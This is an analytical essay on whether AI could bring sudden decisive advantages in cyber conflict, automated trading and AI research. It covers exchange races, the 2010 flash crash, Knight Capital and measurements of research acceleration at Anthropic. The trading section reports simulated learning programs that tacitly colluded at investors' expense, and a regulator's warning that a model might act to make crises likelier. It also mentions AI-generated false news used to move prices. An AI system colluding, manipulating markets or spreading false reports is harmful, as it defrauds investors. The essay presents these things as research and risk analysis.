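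Defenders can get ahead if developers give them powerful models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In early May, Axios judged that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 scored nearly as well only about three weeks later. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this comparison was partly misleading, because some tests had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and others were too easy to show the difference between the two models. The April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing ways to exploit flaws. The head start in this skill was therefore longer than the first scores suggested, but even a lead of several months is short compared with the time many organisations need to repair their systems.

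### Can a cyber attack decide a conflict?

A state can win a contest over one network without winning a war. Several political scientists have argued for more than a decade that cyber operations rarely decide conflicts between states, for reasons that do not depend on the attackers' skill.

Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the damage from a cyber attack is usually temporary. An attack may switch off a radar or a power station, but it cannot occupy territory, and the victim can restore the system unless someone uses the interruption to attack with conventional force. Threats also work poorly, because a government that reveals how it could attack gives its opponent a chance to repair the flaw, while a vague threat may not convince anyone.

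Jon Lindsay reaches a similar conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). People often cite Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, as proof that cyber weapons can do serious physical harm. Lindsay emphasises that it required a great deal of intelligence, engineering and planning, and that it delayed the Iranian programme only temporarily. He argues that the most ambitious attacks favour powerful states over small groups because the difficult part is understanding the target.

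AI might weaken this argument. If agents can study an unfamiliar system and plan an attack on it, a small group may no longer need a large staff of specialists. The newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is slight evidence for this, since that network represents industrial equipment. But a simulation with seven steps and no defenders is far easier than a secret facility whose design the attacker has to discover and which they cannot practise on.

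Lennart Maschmeyer offers a more general explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that when attackers improve the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects or their control over those effects, the other two tend to get worse. His main evidence is Russia's operations against Ukraine. An attack on the power grid in December 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored their electricity within hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, but it spread around the world and reached Russian companies too.

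The reports from 2026 fit the trilemma fairly well. Attackers became much faster and reached more targets, but their tools left obvious traces and mostly exploited simple flaws. None of the reported campaigns caused intense, precisely controlled damage to a well-defended target. A better system can improve speed, intensity and control together, so Maschmeyer's trade-off is not a fixed limit. If later agents become quieter as well as faster, that would suggest AI is easing the trade-off, rather than helping attackers gain one quality by giving up another.

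A decisive operation would probably have to disable several important systems at the same time, so it is another chain in which every part must succeed. Suppose an attacker must disable ten separate systems on the morning of an invasion. If the chance of disabling each one is 60%, the chance of disabling all ten is 0.6%, but at 95% each it is about 60%. An attacker could therefore beat many individual systems for some time before the combined operation had a realistic chance, and that chance could then rise quickly. If all ten systems ran the same faulty program, finding one flaw might let the attacker disable all of them, and the rise could come much sooner.

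Even a successful combined operation would only create an opportunity. In February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems as Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, but Ukraine kept fighting. The interruption has to happen in the right place and last long enough for an army to use it before the defenders recover. Such timing also mattered on the Meuse in 1940, and it depends on much more than the quality of an AI system.

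The evidence so far supports many small, sudden shifts in attackers' favour better than one large one. An organisation can go from fairly safe to probably losing within months, especially if it relies on fixing flaws within a day or two and has little ability to detect intruders. Across thousands of organisations, these losses look like a rapid but gradual rise in crime and espionage. The more worrying exception is software shared by a large part of an economy, where a single flaw could let attackers win against many organisations on the same day.

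## Automated trading

Financial markets have a weakness similar to that of widely shared software, because thousands of traders depend on the same few exchanges and react to the same prices. AI could affect markets suddenly in two ways. A trader with slightly better methods might start winning contests it used to lose, while the market keeps working as before. Or the market might fail for a while, with shares trading at prices nobody thinks are right.

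### Races for a stale price

Most exchanges run a continuous order book. Traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and the exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Many offers come from market makers, firms that are always willing to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Market makers earn the difference, called the spread, for this service.

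Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at £10.00, and a price change on another exchange shows that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel the stale offer, and at the same moment other traders send orders to buy at £10.00. Nobody gains if the cancellation arrives first. But if one of the orders does, its sender gains 5p at the market maker's expense, and traders whose orders arrive a moment later get nothing.

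Firms can profit in this way without secret information. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) shows that this holds even if all the firms see the news at the same time and are equally fast, because the exchange still has to process one message first. If ten such firms compete, the one that made the offer loses the race 90% of the time. It recovers its losses from ordinary investors by charging a wider spread.

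Budish and colleagues' main example is a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. The two prices move almost together over an hour, but in 2011 the median correlation between their movements over a hundredth of a second was only 0.09. About a thousand times a day, the fastest trader could buy whichever was briefly underpriced and sell the other. They estimate that these trades were worth about $75 million a year.

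In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. An industry observer said that anyone trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead". An improvement of less than a fifth in one component could therefore suddenly change who won. But by 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, making the cable obsolete.

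The median duration of these arbitrage opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Faster trading raised the speed needed to catch an opportunity but did not use up the opportunities. Traders would all have been better off if they had agreed not to spend money on speed, but each had a reason to break such an agreement.

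### How much the races are worth

Ordinary market data record completed trades but not failed attempts, so researchers could not observe most races directly. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders and cancellations that came too late. The records cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain roughly 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies.

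They found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, or 44% if messages up to three milliseconds apart count as one race.

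The average race was worth only about £2, and in one race in five the winner had lost money a second later. Prizes totalled about £60 million a year in Britain, from which Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to about $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The races cost investors about £42 per £1 million traded. That is too little to matter much to a household with a pension, but they estimate that removing the races would cut the market's cost of trading by 17%.

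Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so they dominated mainly by taking part so often, and they often raced each other. Each race is highly decisive, but the leading firms were so evenly matched that none won every time. A firm that became 20 microseconds faster than the rest might take most of the prizes for a few months, until its rivals bought the same equipment. A full year's British prizes would still total less than Spread Networks spent on its cable.

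### Removing the threshold

These races are decisive because of the exchange's rules, which the exchange could change. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, treat them as if they had arrived together, and carry out every trade at the single price where supply meets demand. They suggested an auction every second in their 2013 version, and gave a tenth of a second as an example in the version published in 2015.

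Suppose auctions take place every second and one trader is a millisecond faster than the others. The advantage matters only if news arrives during the one millisecond of each interval when the fast trader can still react before the auction and the others cannot. In general, if auctions take place at intervals of τ, a speed advantage of δ is worth only δ/τ as much as in continuous trading.

Auctions also make fast traders who see the same news compete on price. If a stale offer at £10.00 is still there when the auction closes, two traders who both want it have to outbid each other. Their bids push the price up towards £10.05, and the profit disappears.

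Some economists think batching would create new costs. In *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) consider a market where some buyers know more than the market makers, so each buy order is a sign that the share is worth more. In their example, a seller has two shares. Each share is worth 1 if one buyer appears and 2 if two appear, and the two cases are equally likely. The highest-priced offer needed to fill the buy orders sets the price for everyone.

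The seller can profit despite competition. Offering the first share at 1 and the second at 2 would earn nothing, but asking 1.5 for the first share gains 0.5 if one buyer comes and loses nothing if two do. A rival who undercuts by offering a share at 1.2 gains 0.2 if there is one buyer. If there are two, they take the offers at 1.2 and 1.5 and both pay 1.5, so the rival sells a share worth 2 for 1.5. The rival loses on average, so the seller can keep the higher price. In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model, auctions are worse for investors than continuous trading when trading is heavy and informed traders are common. As a fix, they suggest letting traders make their offers depend on how much demand the auction attracts.

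In *Discrete or continuous trading*, Haas and Zoican (2016) reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, fast firms' quotes can go stale before the auction clears, and auctions can make trading more expensive unless they are very frequent or very rare.

Auctions also face practical obstacles. Mark Hemsley, chief executive of the exchange BATS Chi-X Europe, doubted that an exchange holding auctions could work beside others that trade continuously, Markets Media reports. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to make speed worthless. In January 2019, periodic auctions handled only about 1.5% of trading on European venues.

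The best real test was a change in the opposite direction, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest shares with similar ones in South Korea, to allow for the start of the pandemic in the same month. Market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders after the change, as the theory predicts. Trading costs rose for the most heavily traded shares and stayed about the same for the least traded. Trading volume also rose, which benefits an exchange that charges by volume.

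Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) describes the same event as a success for continuous trading, citing lower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer. Citadel Securities is a large market maker and has an interest in the answer. The comparison with Korea makes the academic study more convincing, but one change during a pandemic cannot settle the question. The event does suggest that an exchange can make a small speed advantage matter much more or much less by rewriting a rule.

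### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares, published the official account that September. It begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

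High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, although hardly anyone new was buying. The selling program set its pace according to volume, so it sold faster just as buyers were disappearing.

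At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts began to recover. By then many firms had switched off their programs for trading individual shares. With few genuine offers left, some orders were filled at absurd prices that market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. Compliance Week reported at the time that investigators also suspected some exchanges had made things worse by slowing trading while others continued.

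In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined records of every trade in these futures on that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell, which suggests that those traders did not start the crash. They did not stop it because they normally hold very few contracts for very short periods, and so could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. American authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day that he never meant to carry out, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

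On 6 May 2010, one very large order set trading programs reacting to each other, and they produced a crash. The programs had worked well enough on other days, and nobody had gained a new advantage. Someone could have tested each program separately and found nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital

Two years later, a single firm failed just as abruptly. Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

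Knight was updating the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005, Knight's programmers had moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled Power Peg to stop. They did not retest Power Peg afterward, but it could do no harm while it was switched off.

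In July 2012 a technician at Knight copied the new code to only seven of the system's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept buying and selling shares without registering that it had already filled the orders. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades in 154 different shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them.

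The staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because they guessed that it was to blame. Those servers then started to use Power Peg too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the system sending the orders.

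According to Finextra, a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco. Knight's case shows that integration can cause sudden losses as well as sudden gains. The old function, the reused switch and the missing copy were each harmless alone, but the connection between them nearly bankrupted the company before its staff understood what was happening. A firm that joins language models to its trading systems adds many more such connections, and an automatic limit on losses would probably protect it better than a person watching a screen.

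### What language models add

Language models cannot compete directly in races that traders win by microseconds. A model that takes one second to answer takes 100,000 times as long as a ten-microsecond winning margin. It might still help someone write a faster trading program, which would then run without the model. Language models are more promising for work done over minutes or days, such as reading news or choosing a strategy.

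Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang tested the first of these in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). They asked ChatGPT whether headlines were good or bad for the companies they mentioned, and its answers helped predict the next day's returns, mainly for small companies and after bad news. In a later version, they report that profits from this method declined as more people used language models. The lag before rivals catch up seems to be short, which is not surprising when anyone can send a headline to a model.

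Automated reading also lets people move prices quickly with false reports. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once people saw that the report was false. An operator with many accounts and a language model could now produce a false story with apparently independent confirmation, or spread orders across accounts to hide who is placing them. This would be fraud rather than better trading, and the profit would depend on closing the trades before anyone checked.

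### Trading contests

The best-known contest between models took place in October and November 2025. The company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days, with the same instructions and numerical market data. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last. Bitcoin ended the period close to where it started.

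Two profitable traders out of six is roughly what luck would produce. If each had an even chance of making money, at least two would do so 89% of the time. Seventeen days is also far too short to recognise a good trader. Let S be a trader's average yearly gain over a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that gain. After T years,

chance of being ahead of the benchmark ≈ Φ(S · √T)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A trader with S = 1, which would be a very good record for a fund, is ahead after 17 days only 59% of the time. After a year the figure is 84%, and after four years 98%.

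Longer tests show little sign of a breakthrough. *StockBench* (2025) had models trade 20 large American shares using data from March to June 2025, and most struggled to beat buying and holding the shares. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days in shares and prediction markets, and found that models with high scores on a general ranking did not trade better than others. These results don't rule out some skill, because even a trader with S = 1 would have a one-in-three chance of trailing its benchmark over 50 trading days.

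Researchers can get longer samples by testing on past data, but a model's training text may include reports of how those shares performed. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues tested published strategies on data covering two decades and more than 100 shares. Most of the advantages found in earlier, narrower tests became much smaller or vanished. The strategies took too little risk when markets rose and too much when markets fell.

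All these tests used models that are now at least a year old, and most gave them a fairly simple harness. A modern agent that can write and test its own statistical programs might do considerably better. It would need to be right only slightly more than half the time. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, who helped to run the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If trades are independent and gains and losses are the same size, such a trader has a 52% chance of more wins than losses in 100 trades, but a 93% chance in 10,000. A small advantage therefore adds up, provided that the trader can find thousands of separate opportunities to use it.

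### Collusion and herding

Trading programs may also learn to compete less with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several informed traders used reinforcement learning, a method that favors actions that have earned more in the past. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, which kept their profits high at the expense of other investors.

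The programs did this in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they learned something like a threat. If the price moved so much that one program had probably traded too aggressively, the others traded aggressively too, and all of them earned less for a while. When prices were noisier, the cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. A program that lost money by chance on an aggressive trade stopped trying it, so it never discovered that the trade was profitable on average. If all the programs shared this flaw, they all became cautious and together earned more than they would have by learning correctly. The second case would be particularly hard for a regulator because the programs have no agreement, or even a strategy that resembles one.

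These were simple learning programs that needed a very long period of practice in a simulated market. No one knows whether language-model agents would do the same in a real market, where new competitors keep arriving. If they did, a group of traders would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, and the change would probably be gradual.

Herding is a more plausible source of sudden trouble. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of deciding to sell on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that 30 or more sell together is less than one in a million. If they all follow one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell at once. In both cases, an average of 10 funds sell per day.

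Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment in which people often copied earlier traders instead of using their own information. The models did this less than people did, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow the herd. In the simulated market of Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), models followed their instructions closely, even when this was unprofitable. Traders with similar models and instructions might therefore all make the same mistake, even without copying one another.

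Regulators mostly treat this as a risk to prepare for. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, listed dependence on a few suppliers and more closely correlated markets among its main concerns about AI. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could take similar positions and all try to exit them when markets are under stress, and that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The International Monetary Fund expected in October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient but also faster and more opaque, and it advised regulators to review their rules for halting trading.

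### Halts, copies and the size of the prize

Unlike an army under attack, a market can stop the contest by halting trading. After 2010 American regulators introduced price limits for individual shares, with a five-minute pause if trading cannot continue within them. The whole share market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day before late afternoon. This happened four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time.

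A trading halt works best when the cause is a mechanical fault or a temporary lack of buyers. It can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for the day after a fall of 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to do so before the limit was reached, the market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities dropped the rule. A halt also doesn't help much if a hundred funds use the same AI model and it gives the same advice when trading resumes. Another possibility is a permanently slower market. Jagannathan finds in a model of trading that holding auctions only once a minute would make price crashes considerably less severe.

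The main obstacle to a single trader's lasting dominance is that other traders copy successful strategies. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published ways of predicting share returns. The returns were 58% lower after publication than in the data originally studied. Some of that decline came from flukes in the original data, since returns were already 26% lower between the end of that data and publication. The rest suggests that investors had read the papers and copied the methods.

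Secret methods can last much longer. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that Renaissance's main fund earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. A firm with a better way of using AI could perhaps do the same. But Renaissance has kept that fund fairly small and closed it to outside investors, because large trades move prices against the trader. A strategy that earns 66% on $10 billion would probably earn far less on $1 trillion, so even an exceptional trader cannot simply keep growing until it dominates the market.

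Much of the gain from trading is someone else's loss. If one firm wins every race to trade on a stale price, its profit comes from market makers and, through them, investors, while companies produce the same goods as before. More accurate prices help investment reach the right companies, but knowing a price a few microseconds earlier hardly affects which factories get built. A sudden change in who wins could therefore make a small group very rich within months without visibly changing national income. The 2010 flash crash ended before most companies could have noticed it, but a long market failure would be more serious because companies and banks need the market to raise money.

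## Automating AI research

A laboratory that builds a better AI model also gets a better research tool, so each improvement could make the next one easier. The laboratory's advantage might therefore grow as it progresses, whereas a trader's advantage tends to shrink as the trader grows, because large trades move prices. If the laboratory's models improved fast enough, it might also gain an advantage in many other contests, including cyber operations and trading.

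People who expect a sudden change in AI research may mean quite different events. Humans might stop being the slowest part of the work. Improvements might start to speed each other up, even without more money or staff. Or one developer might get so far ahead that nobody can catch or stop it. Each event has its own threshold, and a laboratory close to one may be far from the others.

### The last human bottleneck

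Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, about the limits of computers that do many calculations at once. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest keeps its old pace, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does its share almost instantly, the term f/s is close to zero and the speedup is limited to 1/(1 − f). Automating 90% of the work therefore makes research at most ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it at most a hundred times faster. As with the job of ten tasks, most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, doubles the limit.

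However, automating the last human step brings a jump in speed only if everything else is already fast. Suppose a team needs eight days to write the code for an experiment, two days to decide what to test and interpret the result, and ten days to run the experiment on the company's computers. If AI writes the code instantly, the cycle falls from 20 days to 12. If AI also makes the decisions instantly, it falls to 10, so full automation only doubles the original speed. Now suppose the run takes 0.2 days, or about five hours, so that the cycle takes 10.2 days before any automation. Automating the code makes it 4.6 times faster, and automating the decisions as well makes it 51 times faster. Automating the decisions therefore multiplies the speed by 11, compared with 1.2 when the run took ten days.

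The law also assumes that people keep working the same way, but they probably won't once their own work is causing the delay. They can let a model make small decisions, or test five ideas at once and check only the promising results. Such changes would make the approach to full automation more gradual, though the research might get worse if nobody closely checks experiments that a model chose badly.

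### When each improvement speeds up the next

Research could become a hundred times faster and then stay at that pace, or slow down again. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on feedback. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. In a model that economists often use for this question, the growth rate of A is proportional to

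R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but λ may well be lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). With r = λ/β, each doubling of the software takes 2^(β(1 − r)) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

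The table assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 122 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 11.7 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 3.6 | 0.16 | 14 months |

Crossing the threshold at r = 1 makes little difference at first. A laboratory with r = 1.05 needs about nine years for ten doublings, and one with r = 0.95 needs about twelve. Even at r = 1.2, the tenth doubling still takes more than three months. In the model, infinitely many doublings would follow within the next two years, which is impossible, so some physical limit must stop the process earlier. A change within months requires r well above 1, or a first doubling that takes much less than a year.

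*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this kind of feedback to nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out grows exponentially instead. The comparison correctly illustrates how a smooth change can have an abrupt result. But a nuclear reaction passes through a thousand generations in a tiny fraction of a second. At 1.01 neutrons per neutron, a thousand generations multiply the reaction about 20,000-fold, while at 0.99 they reduce it by a similar factor. Each new generation of AI software has so far taken months, so the effect of an r slightly above 1 would have few generations to build up. The comparison also fails below the threshold, where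 a chain reaction dies out but software keeps improving.

A large burst of progress is possible even below the threshold. Suppose that full automation immediately makes research five times faster, so that the next doubling of the software takes ten weeks instead of a year. If r = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling then takes longer than the last, and the ninth takes about a year again. The first eight doublings take about three and a half years in total, instead of eight years. A rival or a government might find that nearly as hard to deal with as a true runaway.

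### Is r above 1?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r could well exceed 1. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden use a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Under the assumptions in the table, ten doublings would take 122 years if r is 0.4 and 14 months if it is 3.6. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

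Researchers get such estimates by comparing how much a field's software improved with how much research effort went into it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* accepts that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial probability that r is above 1. But it argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and calls for targeted experiments. That seems right, because when the plausible range includes values both above and below 1, a central value of 1.2 is only weak evidence that r is above 1.

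The model's assumption of a fixed stock of computers causes a further dispute. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for it. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that thinking and computing power start out equally important, and that thinking becomes unlimited while computing power stays the same. If σ is below 1, the pace of research can rise by at most

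2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The limit is a factor of 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.8, and 512 at σ = 0.9. There is no limit if σ is 1 or more. A fairly small difference in σ can therefore determine whether scarce computing power stops the loop almost immediately or hardly matters.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power replace each other easily, but in a second version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly replace each other at all. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

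People who expect the loop to continue reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. This is plausible for a while, but skill helps less with discoveries that appear only in very large models, because small tests cannot reveal them. A laboratory could study this now by giving similar teams of agents different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

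### The laboratories' own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead, meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. The index put the share at 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

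Part of that rise, which looks like a flip in progress, may come from how the index is defined. A task adds nothing to the index while a person leads it, even if Claude does most of the work, and counts in full once Claude leads. Steady improvement can therefore add many tasks to the index within a few months. The effect on speed is also smaller than a reader might infer from the index. If the tasks that make up the 26% had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of 1.35.

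In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall figure above 2 plausible.

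OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

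### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

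METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On the main measurement, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

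The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR says this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. On Epoch AI's public index, its best model in early October 2025 was 3.6 points behind OpenAI's, and by February 2026 the two companies were nearly level. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic had made up roughly three months. Fifteen months of progress in a year would look like a speed-up of 1.25 even if the frontier had not accelerated. This calculation is rough because the scores are uncertain by several points, and it leaves most of METR's figure unexplained.

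Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that public models as a group had accelerated on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Those models first appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced in a straight line since then. By contrast, the acceleration that METR measured is clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one step up with Mythos. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

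METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but calls that estimate substantially uncertain. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old rate. By Amdahl's law, eliminating 44% of the earlier research time would produce the same speedup.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A 12-fold gain is still compatible with a doubling of the overall pace, which would result if the gain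 applied to 55% of the work and the rest did not speed up.

METR's finding mostly concerns the first threshold. People at Anthropic still do the research, with AI as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The doubled pace is not enough to determine whether r is above 1, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the same period. Measuring the feedback itself would require knowing how fast the software would improve if computing power stayed constant. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the work, and it says it is not confident in this conclusion.

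Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings and defended the cuts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Some of METR's staff had not expected the result. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

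### Can a lead become decisive?

Faster research alone does not let a laboratory defeat its competitors. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord expected that a slow transition to advanced AI would leave several developers competing, because companies would probably license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. They added that this would preserve more of the existing balance of power and make any single failure less dangerous, though they were unsure whether having several competing AI systems would be good overall.

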